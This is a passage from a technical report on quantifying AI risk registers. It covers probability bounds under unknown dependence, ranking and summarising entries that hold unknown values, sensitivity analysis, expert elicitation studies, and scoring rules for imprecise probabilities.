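Experts often estimate the probability of each step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The probability that all the steps happen then depends on how they are linked. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with two events that have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. The probability of both is 0.22 if the rarer event happens only when the other does, about 0.064 (0.29 × 0.22) if the events are independent, and 0 if they cannot both happen.

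In 1935 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, following earlier work by George Boole, found the limits that hold whatever the link. For *n* events with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the Fréchet bounds are:

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all occur) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

The upper bound holds because the events cannot all happen together more often than the rarest one happens. The lower bound is above 0 only when the probabilities are so high that the events must sometimes happen together. For example, two events with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 happen together at least 70% of the time.

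When the entries are ranges, the lower bound uses their lower ends and the upper bound uses their upper ends. For the three steps of the attack, the lower bound is max(0, 0.1 + 0 + 0.01 − 2) = 0, and the upper bound is the smallest of 0.3, 1 and 0.02. The resulting range, 0 to 0.02, is more than three times as wide as the one from the conditional chain. The same entries give a cap of 0.6% if the figures are conditional and 2% if they are not, so the register has to record which they are.

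The difference can be far larger for safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts, independently of each other, both fail once in a million. If the dependence is unknown, both might fail as often as once in 1,000, in which case the second safeguard adds nothing. Ferson and colleagues point out that a single fire or flood can disable several components at once, and that in engineering these common causes often outweigh random hardware faults. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) describes an analysis of a pressure tank that assumed the components failed independently. Later analysts replaced its single probabilities with intervals, relaxed the assumption and found that it had led to an underestimate of the probability of failure.

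Harm can occur even if only some of the safeguards fail. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, derives the tightest possible bounds on the probability that at least *k* of *n* events happen. Suppose three safeguards fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and harm follows if at least two fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 12.4%. Without that assumption, it could be anything from 0 to 30%. It is 30% if the safeguards with failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 never fail together, and the third fails whenever either of them does.

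In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, Iskandar (2026) applies the same idea to p-boxes. The method cuts each input's p-box into slices, then searches for the ways of spreading probability over all combinations of slices that give the lowest and highest results. In an example model, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence produced narrower results. Iskandar says that independence is a very common assumption in this kind of analysis and "rarely receives scrutiny".

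Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current AI risk models also assume independent parameters, which is rarely justified. For example, a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Modelling the dependence between every pair of parameters soon becomes impractical, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Each dependence also needs its own estimate, which may be so uncertain that it defeats the purpose of modelling the dependence. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical argument for models with few parameters.

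Murray and colleagues partly account for dependence between parameters. In each run of their simulation, they draw every parameter from the same expert, so an expert's general optimism or pessimism carries through the whole calculation. They acknowledge that easier attacks could attract more people, but they don't model this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

Ranges protect against errors that go in the same direction. The cap of 0.006 already allows for every step's true value being at the top of its range. Ferson and colleagues note that when analysts know one of two quantities only as an interval, the dependence between them usually makes no difference to the result. That applies to errors in the estimates, but dependence between the events themselves still matters, which is why the cap rises to 0.02 when the figures are not conditional. Assessors can often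 avoid this looser bound by asking experts for conditional probabilities from the start.

### Alternative routes and total losses

An attack may have several possible routes, any one of which would be enough. The Fréchet bounds for at least one of several events are:

max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ P(at least one occurs) ≤ min(1, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)

Suppose the chain above, with a probability of 0 to 0.006, is one route to an attack, and assessors cannot bound the probability of a second route at all. The probability of an attack could then be anywhere from 0 to 1, because an unknown route removes the upper limit that remained when only a step in the chain was unknown. Lower limits still apply, so if one route had a probability of at least 0.1, the attack as a whole would too.

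Any list of routes may be incomplete. Modellers can add a "leak" term, an allowance for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to 0 for simplicity and do not claim to have included every route. A leak term ranging from 0 to 1 would better reflect the uncertainty about H3, but it would also raise every upper limit to 1. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that analysts can model only some scenarios, so many current methods may in effect give lower-bound estimates of risk, which suit comparisons between safeguards better than assurances of safety. The 0.6% is therefore an upper limit for one route to a mass-casualty attack, and the hazard as a whole could be more likely.

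Severity causes a different problem, because it often has no natural maximum. An organisation's expected yearly loss is the sum of likelihood × loss over all its entries. On the UK toolkit's bands, H1 contributes between 0.5 × £10,000 = £5,000 and 0.8 × £50,000 = £40,000. H2 and H3 could each contribute any amount, including nothing, so the total is at least £5,000 with no upper limit. One such entry would be enough to remove the upper limit, even if its likelihood were low, because 0.006 multiplied by an unlimited loss is still unlimited.

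Analysts can still give a subtotal of £5,000 to £40,000 for H1 and list H2 and H3 separately as entries without an upper limit. They can also replace the expected loss with the probability that harm exceeds a fixed level, which is never more than 1. For the chain above, they could say that the chance of a mass-casualty attack by that route this year is at most 0.6%, even though nobody can bound the number of deaths. Some laws already set such thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, which Jackson and colleagues cite, uses $1 billion in damage as one of its thresholds for catastrophic risk.

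### Ranking the example register

The toolkit's maximum score is 25, so every entry in the example register has a finite range. The scores still come from multiplying ordinal levels, however. H1 scores 8. H2 has a severity of 5 and could have any likelihood, so it scores 5 to 25. H3 scores 1 to 25.

Under interval dominance, one entry ranks above another only if its lowest value exceeds the other's highest. The rule is cautious because new evidence cannot reverse the order as long as the true values lie within the ranges. It ranks none of the three entries above another, since H1's score lies inside both of the other ranges and those two overlap. Rules that reduce each range to a single number always produce a ranking, but the ranking depends on which number is chosen.

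| Ranking rule | H1, customer-data leak | H2, help to a weapon maker | H3, loss of control over deployed agents | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 8 | 5–25 | 1–25 | None |
| Highest values | 8 | 25 | 25 | H2 and H3 tied, then H1 |
| Lowest values | 8 | 5 | 1 | H1, H2, H3 |
| Midpoints | 8 | 15 | 13 | H2, H3, H1 |

Using the highest or lowest score in each range gives the same scores as the default rules that set missing entries to the highest or lowest level, so it reverses the order in the same way. A midpoint avoids these extremes, but its value depends on whether the assessor takes it before or after combining likelihood and severity. The middle of H3's range of scores is 13, whereas the middle-level default gave it 9.

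Interval dominance is more useful in a longer register. For example, H1 ranks above a hazard with an unknown likelihood and a severity of 1, which scores 1 to 5, and below a hazard with a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 4 or 5, which scores 20 to 25. Where the rule leaves two entries unordered, assessors can work out what evidence would order them. For H2, evidence that the probability of an attack is at least 5% would place it above the data leak.

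In the opposite case, a hazard as severe as H2 with the chain's likelihood of 0 to 0.006 would be at likelihood level 1 and score exactly 5. Interval dominance would then rank a possible mass-casualty attack below a customer-data leak. The ranges are sound, but the toolkit's top severity level covers every loss above £1 million, so the score doesn't reflect how much worse the attack would be.

Knowing how two hazards are linked can also settle their order. For example, the likelihoods of H2 and H3 may both rise as the model becomes more capable. If assessors could show that the two hazards always have the same likelihood level, H2 would never score below H3, because its severity is at the maximum. Interval dominance would still leave them unordered, because it compares the lowest score of one with the highest score of the other, even if those two scores could not occur together.

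Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between risk models on which of several safeguards would reduce damage most may matter more for decisions than the models' absolute accuracy. Two models may agree on this even when they give very different figures for yearly damage.

### Summarising the whole register

Senior managers may want a single figure for the whole register. The table shows four ways to summarise the example register, with H2 and H3 scored at the lowest, middle and highest values of their ranges.

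| Summary | H2 and H3 at lowest | H2 and H3 at midpoint | H2 and H3 at highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| Average score | 4.7 | 12 | 19.3 |
| Maximum or average without H2 and H3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ranked list with a count of unknowns | H1 at 8; two unknown | H1 at 8; two unknown | H1 at 8; two unknown |

A cautious organisation that reports the maximum would use the highest values, so one unknown can fix the result at 25. Halving H1's score or finding a good upper limit for H3 would not change the result, because H2 alone would keep it at 25. PRA for AI's rule of keeping the highest estimate has the same drawback. The maximum is still a reasonable first check on whether anything in the register could be extreme, but it is a poor measure of progress from year to year.

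Calculating an average requires inventing a value for every unknown, and in the example the choice of value can change the average from 4.7 to 19.3. The average also falls when a team adds trivial hazards. Ten new entries with a score of 1 would reduce the average of 19.3 to 5.2, although the organisation would be no safer.

Averaging is more useful when several models estimate the same hazard. Jackson and colleagues favour combining the results of several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do with Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models with greater predictive skill. Forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, so the weights would rest largely on judgement. Jackson and colleagues also value disagreement between models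 because it helps identify the assumptions that matter most. An organisation that used an average would therefore need to publish the separate results as well.

Dropping the unknown entries gives the simplest summary but also the most misleading. Both the maximum and the average become 8, as if the data leak were the organisation's only hazard. Reported risk can also fall when assessors become less certain. If they had rated H2 at 25 and then decided that its likelihood was unknown, the register's maximum would fall from 25 to 8.

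Showing a count of unknowns beside the ranked list avoids both inventing values and omitting entries. For the example register, the summary would be "one ranked entry, with a score of 8; two entries unknown". The count alone is crude, because an unknown entry for a minor fault counts as much as H2, and splitting H3 into five rows could raise the count from two to six without changing the hazard. The summary for managers should therefore also list the unknown entries by name, with their ranges, in order of their lowest possible severity. H2 would come first, because its severity is 5 whatever its likelihood, and H3 would follow. This takes more space than a single score, but it is the only one of the four summaries that preserves what the assessors know.

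### Finding the unknown that matters most

An organisation with many unknowns has to decide which to investigate. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how changes in the inputs to a calculation affect its result. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, describe a version for ranges that they call "pinching". The analyst replaces one uncertain input with a single value or a narrower range, repeats the calculation and measures how much the result narrows:

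reduction = 1 − (width of the new result ÷ width of the original result)

After doing this for each input, the analyst can rank the inputs. The table shows the method applied to the conditional chain, whose original range is 0 to 0.006.

| Step | Original range | Result with the step at its midpoint | Reduction at the midpoint | Reduction across all possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.1–0.3 | 0–0.004 | 33% | 0–67% |
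| Completed weapon | 0–1 | 0.0005–0.003 | 58% | 17–100% |
| Mass casualties | 0.01–0.02 | 0–0.0045 | 25% | 0–50% |

At the midpoints, fixing the unknown step would narrow the result most. The three reductions add up to more than 100%, and Ferson and Tucker warn that they are not shares of a whole. A more serious difficulty is that the reduction depends on the value the analyst chooses, as the last column shows. If the unknown step turned out to be certain, the result would narrow by only 17%, less than the 33% from fixing the first step at its midpoint. In one of Ferson and Tucker's examples, the reduction from a single input could be anything from 0 to about 66%. They mention that this freedom makes the method open to gaming when several interests are involved, so analysts should report the whole range of reductions.

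Analysts can also pinch their ignorance about dependence. In an example that added two uncertain quantities, Ferson and Tucker found that assuming independence narrowed the result by about 30%, nearly as much as replacing either quantity's p-box with a precise distribution. The effect is stronger in the weapon example, where the starting range is 0 to 0.02 if the three figures are separate probabilities with unknown dependence. Learning that the unknown step has a probability of 0.5 would not narrow this range, because the upper bound comes from the rarest step. Learning that the steps are independent would cut the upper bound to 0.006, narrowing the range by 70%. It may therefore be most valuable to find out how two steps are related, but most registers have no field for this.

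Jackson and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis partly because nobody can yet check AI risk models against the catastrophes they describe. If a large change in a parameter barely affects the result, an error in that parameter matters less. They caution that passing such a test does not guarantee that a model is accurate. A large reduction also does not show that anyone can obtain the missing information, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

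Analysts have to test losses without an upper limit together rather than one at a time. Murray and colleagues expect sensitivity analysis to direct attention first to quantities such as damage, because probabilities cannot exceed 1 and quantities have no such limit. In the example register, however, pinching one entry at a time would not direct attention to the losses. The total expected loss has an upper limit only if the losses for both H2 and H3 do, so finding a maximum for just one of them would show no improvement, as if neither loss mattered.

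## How assessors use each format, and how entries are checked

Totals and rankings depend on what assessors enter, which depends partly on what the form allows. Expert surveys provide some evidence of how people use each format. Point probabilities and ranges of measurable quantities are straightforward to check afterwards, but a probability left unknown is much harder to check.

### The 2026 Delphi study

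A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds, showing them an anonymous summary of each other's answers and letting them revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive research contributions. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other participants came through a public form and professional networks.

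For severity, each expert distributed 100 points across five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to show how likely each level of harm from a given risk was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech publishes the question with the data. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts answered once for "business as usual", with no further AI-specific safeguards, and once for a future with "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards.

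Experts split 100 points across five levels of harm, so they can be as definite or as unsure as they like. One expert, assessing unfair discrimination under business as usual, put 70 points on "substantial" harm and 30 on "severe". Someone with no idea could put 20 on each level, but this would record a uniform distribution, in which all five levels are equally likely, rather than an unknown level that could fall anywhere in the range.

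The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In later rounds, experts saw histograms of the group's answers, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, some written by AI. The form already contained their earlier answers, so an unchanged answer could mean that an expert had reconsidered it or had left it alone. All three rounds were finished by 214 experts (79%). They rated only risks within their expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

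Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts in this field | Average severity (1–5) | Catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophic harm, pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
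| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

With pragmatic safeguards, environmental harm also stayed above 10%, as did inequality and unemployment, and no risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures into a probability of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask about that and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

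The average severity scores are less informative than the probabilities. They are calculated as if the five levels were equally spaced numbers, an assumption Krisper criticised in risk matrices. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same average, although experts gave dangerous capabilities a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe.

Readers can also mistake the 95% intervals for the spread of individual answers, which is much wider. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. With 120 raters, an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard deviation between experts of roughly 26 percentage points. That is larger than the 21.5% average, and since nobody could enter less than zero, many experts must have entered far less than the average and some far more. Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts disagreed sharply about the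 probability of catastrophe. A register that recorded only "21.5%" or "17–26%" would not show this disagreement.

### How the scale and the question changed the answers

An early version of the scale set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey thought this was too low, and some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Experts could therefore have rated those risks as near-certain catastrophes without expecting anything to get worse. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey more demanding.

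The study also asked everyone, whatever their expertise, to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%). Both also rank near the top for severity, but overreliance on AI ranked 8th for concern and only 20th for severity. This shows that an organisation could get a different order of priorities from one panel by changing the question. It isn't a clean test of format, because a different group answered each question and concern is not the same as severity.

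Experts gave point ratings, on a five-point scale, for how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most were on the median. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". A 3 in a register may therefore reflect more disagreement than a 5, and a reader who sees only the 3 might think experts agreed that the risk is moderate.

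### Whether experts could decline to answer

Experts could skip risks outside their expertise. They also had a "Don't know" option when rating vulnerability and responsibility, but the study describes no such option for severity. An expert who rated a risk but could not judge its severity still had to allocate 100 points.

None of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale included AI systems as victims, so Saeri and colleagues told experts rating AI welfare, which concerns possible harm to AI systems themselves, to adapt the one for human and civil rights. Several experts commented that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, not a view of how important the risk was. Saeri and colleagues omitted AI welfare from the main charts and asked readers not to interpret its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant. But they still included it in their finding that "all 24" risks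 have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. A "cannot judge" option would have let them report how many experts had no real answer and average the remaining ratings.

The study's other limitations mostly concern who answered. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, not one million, so it is unclear how much of the gap between these estimates and the panel's comes from the definition and how much from the people. The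 panel's averages are a useful record of what specialists believe, but they should not be copied into a register as measured likelihoods.

### Probabilities from benchmark results

In a much smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cyber security experts for a single probability that a criminal group would create working malware with the help of a language model. They published every answer. The experts were told only the hardest task that the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The study used five tasks of increasing difficulty, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes for the first to 330 minutes for the last.

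The two-hour workshop took place online, with the experts in two groups. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read about it and give an estimate, five minutes to discuss the group's estimates, and two and a half minutes to revise their own. They all started from the same baseline, a 25% chance of success without a language model.

The average rose to 30–35% for the models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. These averages come from very few people. Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of the seven because they had misunderstood what they were estimating. The raw data for the last three tasks come from five experts.

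Discussion helped when an expert had probably misread the question. On the easiest task, one expert began at 75% while everyone else was between 25% and 35%, and moved to 30% after discussion. On the hardest task, the experts were still far apart after discussion, with three at 70%, 70% and 75% and two at 38%. The average is 58%, which is at least 12 points from every individual answer.

Murray and colleagues trace this gap to different views of what the test results mean. The group with the higher estimate thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. The group with the lower estimate thought that real attacks are messier than isolated exercises and that few criminals know how to use a model well. A register should therefore record the disagreement, with both estimates and the reasons for each. A trial in which people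 attempt the real work with and without a model could help decide between the two estimates.

The answers also depended on the procedure. Several estimates for the easier tasks were only a fraction above the baseline, such as 25.1% and 25.5%, which suggests that the experts adjusted the number they were given instead of forming their own. Some said afterwards that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed them to raise each estimate. Experts also asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a task every time or only once. People who assume different answers are estimating different probabilities, and the point format has no place to show that.

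### Ranges from experts tend to be too narrow

Assessors who give a range can still claim too much, because people usually make their ranges too narrow. When psychologists ask for 90% intervals on questions with known answers, such as the length of a river, the intervals often contain the true value only about half the time. Experts are prone to the same error, although those who get fast and regular feedback, such as weather forecasters, can learn to do much better. Assessors of H2, the help to a weapon maker, get no such feedback.

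An organisation can test its assessors by asking them for 90% intervals on questions whose answers it knows, such as the costs of past incidents that the assessors have not seen. Twenty questions are enough to reveal a serious problem. If an assessor's 90% intervals contain the true answer 90% of the time, four or more misses out of twenty would happen by chance about 13% of the time, but six or more would happen only about 1% of the time. An assessor whose intervals contain the true answer half the time would miss about ten. The test measures a general tendency, and an assessor who does well on incident costs may still be overconfident about a hazard without precedent.

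Researchers have designed procedures to reduce overconfidence. In the IDEA protocol, which Hemming and colleagues set out in a 2018 guide, experts investigate the question and answer it alone, discuss their answers, then estimate again in private. The organisers then aggregate the results. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach agreement. Murray and colleagues followed this protocol in their workshop and cite earlier research in which such discussion made answers more accurate.

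Under IDEA, experts also give the lowest plausible value first, then the highest, then their best guess, and finally their confidence in the range. This order makes it harder to pick a number and add a small margin to it. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, organisers have to rescale the ranges before comparing them, multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by the target confidence divided by the stated confidence. For example, if an expert's best guess is 5% and they are 60% confident in a range of 2% to 11%, the factor for a 90% range is 1.5, and the range becomes 0.5% to 14%. The adjustment assumes that confidence rises in proportion to width, and it can't correct for overconfidence, such as when an expert states 60% confidence but 40% would be accurate.

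The protocol works less well for hazards that cannot be bounded. An expert on H2 could enter 0 and 100% as the plausible extremes with complete confidence, but would still have to supply a best guess, which goes into the group's average. Averaging the ends of ranges can also produce a range that no expert believes. If one expert enters 0–100% and another 1–5%, the average is 0.5–52.5%.

The workload is also heavy. In the later quantitative method from Murray and colleagues, experts answer IDEA's four questions about each quantity in a model, at each of five levels of AI capability. Models often have tens of quantities. With 20, an expert would have to enter 400 numbers per round, or 800 over both rounds. The team therefore lets experts answer in their own time over a longer period, which is less rushed than a two-hour workshop but may make it harder to keep them engaged.

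### Do "no opinion" options remove guesses or effort?

The worry that assessors will choose "unknown" to save work also applies to "no opinion" options in surveys. Some survey researchers expected the option to remove meaningless answers from people who had no real view. Others thought it would encourage satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer without the thinking that a good one requires.

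Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, tested both ideas with nine experiments in three household surveys. The least educated respondents were the most likely to choose "no opinion". This fits either idea, since they might have had fewer opinions or found it harder to express the ones they had. But offering the option did not improve the remaining answers, as it should have if it mainly removed guesses. The researchers concluded that the option discouraged effort and kept some real opinions from being recorded.

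If 10 of the 34 experts on environmental harm in the Delphi study had declined to answer, the average would have come from 24 people, and its standard error would have been about 19% larger. That loss of precision would be acceptable if the ten were guessing, but unnecessary if they knew something.

These experiments made survey designers wary of the option for years. *Estimating Public Opinion from Surveys* (2024) accepts that some respondents use it to avoid effort but argues for re-examining the issue, partly because the original interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone.

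The results apply only partly to a risk register. A survey respondent asked about a policy has an opinion or can form one, but evidence about H2's likelihood may not exist, however hard an assessor thinks. Respondents can also choose "no opinion" without giving a reason, whereas the conditions described earlier are meant to make entering a full-range unknown at least as much work as an estimate. An organisation could test whether they do by having assessors rate the same hazards, randomly assigning each assessor a point form, a range form or a form with an unknown level, and comparing the entries, the time spent and the evidence cited.

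### Scoring points and ranges against events

The Brier score is a standard way to check point probabilities. If an assessor gives an event a probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. In the earlier example of a hundred hazards rated at 10%, of which thirty occurred, the average score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. A rating of 30% for every hazard would have scored 0.21.

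The Brier score is strictly proper, so assessors get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. This incentive is weak for rare hazards. If an assessor believes that a likelihood is 1% but enters 0, the expected score is only 0.0001 worse. For a possible mass-casualty attack, that difference in likelihood may decide whether anyone funds a safeguard. Some organisations may prefer the logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to what happened, because it gives an infinite penalty if an event occurs after an assessor has entered 0.

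The same approach works when an assessor distributes 100 points across severity levels, as in the Delphi study. The score is the sum of the squared errors over the five levels. An even spread of 20 points per level scores 0.80 whatever happens. An assessor who puts 60 on "severe" and 10 on each of the other levels scores 0.20 if the harm is severe and 1.20 otherwise. The panel's forecasts can be scored after 2030 if someone decides which level of harm each risk caused. With only 24 correlated risks, the result would still be weak evidence about the experts' accuracy.

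For a range of a measurable quantity, such as the cost of an incident, analysts can use the interval score. It equals the width of the range plus a penalty if the true value falls outside. For a 90% interval from *l* to *u* and a true value *x*:

score = (*u* − *l*) + 20 × (distance from *x* to the nearest end, if *x* lies outside the interval)

The factor 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss that a 90% interval allows. Suppose an assessor of H1, the data leak, gives a 90% interval of £10,000 to £50,000 for the loss from the next leak. The score is 40,000 if the loss is £30,000, and 40,000 + 20 × 10,000 = 240,000 if the loss is £60,000. A colleague who entered £5,000 to £80,000 would score 75,000 in both cases. The narrower range scores better when it contains the loss, but the penalty for a miss discourages assessors from narrowing their ranges too far.

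Analysts can apply the interval score even to an entry that covers the whole scale. If they treat severity levels as equally spaced, a range of 1 to 5 always scores 4, because it can never miss. A range of 2 to 4 scores 2 if the actual level is inside and 22 if it is 1 or 5. The narrower range therefore has a better expected score only if the assessor thinks the chance of a miss is below 10%. An assessor who cannot exclude the extremes does better with the full range. If the range has no upper limit, as for H3's possible loss in pounds, its width and score are infinite, so analysts need a scale with a top level to make the comparison.

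This check works only for harms that have happened, because it requires an observed severity. It cannot be applied to likelihoods, because nobody observes the true probability of an event.

### Why an unknown probability cannot be scored

An attack in the coming year would rule out only a likelihood of 0 for H2, and a year without one would rule out only a likelihood of 1, so an entry of 0 to 1 remains correct whatever happens. Narrower ranges can be tested when there are many of them. If assessors enter 5–20% for each of a hundred separate hazards, between 5 and 20 of the hazards should cause harm, allowing for chance, and 40 would show that the ranges were too low. If they enter 0 to 1 for every hazard, any number would fit.

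Simple adaptations of the Brier score to ranges fail. If analysts score only the midpoint, a range of 0 to 1 gets 0.25 whatever happens, and so does a confident 50%. If they add a penalty for width, the range always scores worse than 50%, so assessors would enter 50% even when they don't know the likelihood. If they add a reward for width instead, everyone should enter 0 to 1.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. Any such rule assigns each interval one penalty if the event happens and another if it does not. If interval A has lower penalties than interval B in both cases, an assessor does better by reporting A even if B is their honest view. To prevent this, the rule must place all intervals on a single line, along which one penalty falls as the other rises. Single probabilities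 fit on such a line, from 0 to 1. But an interval has two ends that can vary separately, so a rule without sudden jumps can fit all intervals on the line only by giving some of them the same pair of penalties. Assessors then have no incentive to choose the honest one among those.

Philosophers disagree about what follows from this. The philosopher James Joyce argued both that degrees of belief are rational because of their accuracy and that a set of probabilities can represent beliefs better than a single one. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these two claims are incompatible. Other researchers have tried to keep scores for sets of probabilities by letting the scoring rule vary, so that for each coherent set there is some rule under which no other report always does better. This may help to show that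 imprecise beliefs are reasonable, but it is less useful for checking a register, because an organisation would have to know what an assessor actually believed before it could choose the right rule.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that decision makers must tell forecasters how they want to deal with the uncertainty that remains in a range of probabilities. Without that guidance, an assessor with such a range may have no single best report, and cannot choose one without pretending to be more certain.

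Suppose a committee wants assessors to guard against the worst case, so each assessor reports the single probability with the lowest worst-case expected Brier score across their range. For a range of 5–20%, that probability is 20%. It is also 20% for a range of 0–20%, so the committee can't tell from the reported number that the lower ends differ. For 0–100%, it is 50%, which is also what an assessor confident in 50% would report. A committee that knows its own preferences can therefore get a usable number from an unknown entry, but the register still needs to keep the original range.

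### What can be checked about an unknown

Nobody can score an unknown likelihood, but an organisation can check how its assessors use the format over time. The simplest check is whether they narrow the unknown entries. Suppose a register starts the year with 20 unknown entries. By the end, assessors have narrowed 8 using new evidence, renewed 7 after a fresh search, and let 5 expire without review. The 5 expired entries are a management failure, whatever the true likelihoods are. The 7 renewals deserve a closer look, because assessors may have described those hazards too vaguely for any evidence to bear on them.

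The number of ranges narrowed shouldn't be a target by itself, because a team could meet it by guessing. Reviewers should ask what evidence ruled out each discarded level, and whether later evidence led assessors to restore any of them. If assessors narrow H2 from "1 to 5" to "1 to 4" and then have to restore level 5 although neither the model nor its users have changed, the narrowing was premature. If they restore it because a more capable model is now in use, the hazard has changed and the earlier entry may have been right.

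An organisation can also compare how often hazards with different kinds of entry cause harm. In an invented example, 6 of 40 hazards marked unknown cause harm within three years (15%), compared with 5 of 100 hazards with a point rating (5%). This would suggest that managers should not treat unknown hazards as less urgent than rated ones. But the threefold difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 5.5% of the time even if the two groups were equally dangerous. Most registers list fewer hazards than this, so several organisations would probably have to pool their records, using the same definition of an unknown.

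The comparison is fair only if the same threshold for harm applies to both groups and staff look equally hard for incidents in each. Hazards marked unknown may get extra monitoring, in which case staff will find more of their incidents. Assessors should also record each hazard's status before any harm occurs, so that nobody can relabel it afterwards.

The first harm recorded under H2 would be a mass-casualty attack, and no organisation should wait for one to learn whether its entry was reasonable. It could instead count lesser events, such as confirmed attempts to get a model's help with a weapon. Assessors can forecast the number of such attempts next year, using probabilities or ranges, and score the forecasts in the usual way. A good record on these forecasts would show that they understand how people misuse the model, although the chance that an attempt succeeds could remain completely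 unknown.

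## Reporting and comparison between developers, models and years

Regulators, customers and boards often compare one developer's register entries with a competitor's, a new model's with its predecessor's, or this year's with last year's. Within a single register, one team fills in every row using the same scale, but entries from different registers may differ either because one model is more dangerous or only because the assessors recorded the same hazard differently.

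### What has to match

Two entries are comparable only if they use the same scale, period, baseline, default rule and scenario. The period, baseline and scenario figures below are invented.

| Condition | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Scale | A 10% likelihood is level 2 of 5 in the UK toolkit but level 4 of 5 in the UK's National Risk Register |
| Period | A 10% likelihood over five years is about 2% a year, if the yearly likelihood is constant |
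| Baseline | If a model raises a yearly likelihood from 4% to 6%, one developer can report 6% and another 2 percentage points |
| Default rule | H2, the help to a weapon maker, scores 5, 15 or 25, depending on the value that replaces its unknown likelihood |
| Scenario | An attack that kills at least 20 people is at least as likely as one that kills at least 1,000 |

Readers can correct some mismatches themselves. On the toolkit's scale, a likelihood of level 2 is 5–20%. If that is a yearly figure, and each year is independent and has the same likelihood, the likelihood over five years is 23–67%, so the single level becomes a range covering parts of levels 3 and 4. Those assumptions are doubtful for a model that its developer keeps changing. A full-range unknown is easier to convert, because a likelihood of 0–100% over one year is still 0–100% over five, and it covers every level on any other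 scale.

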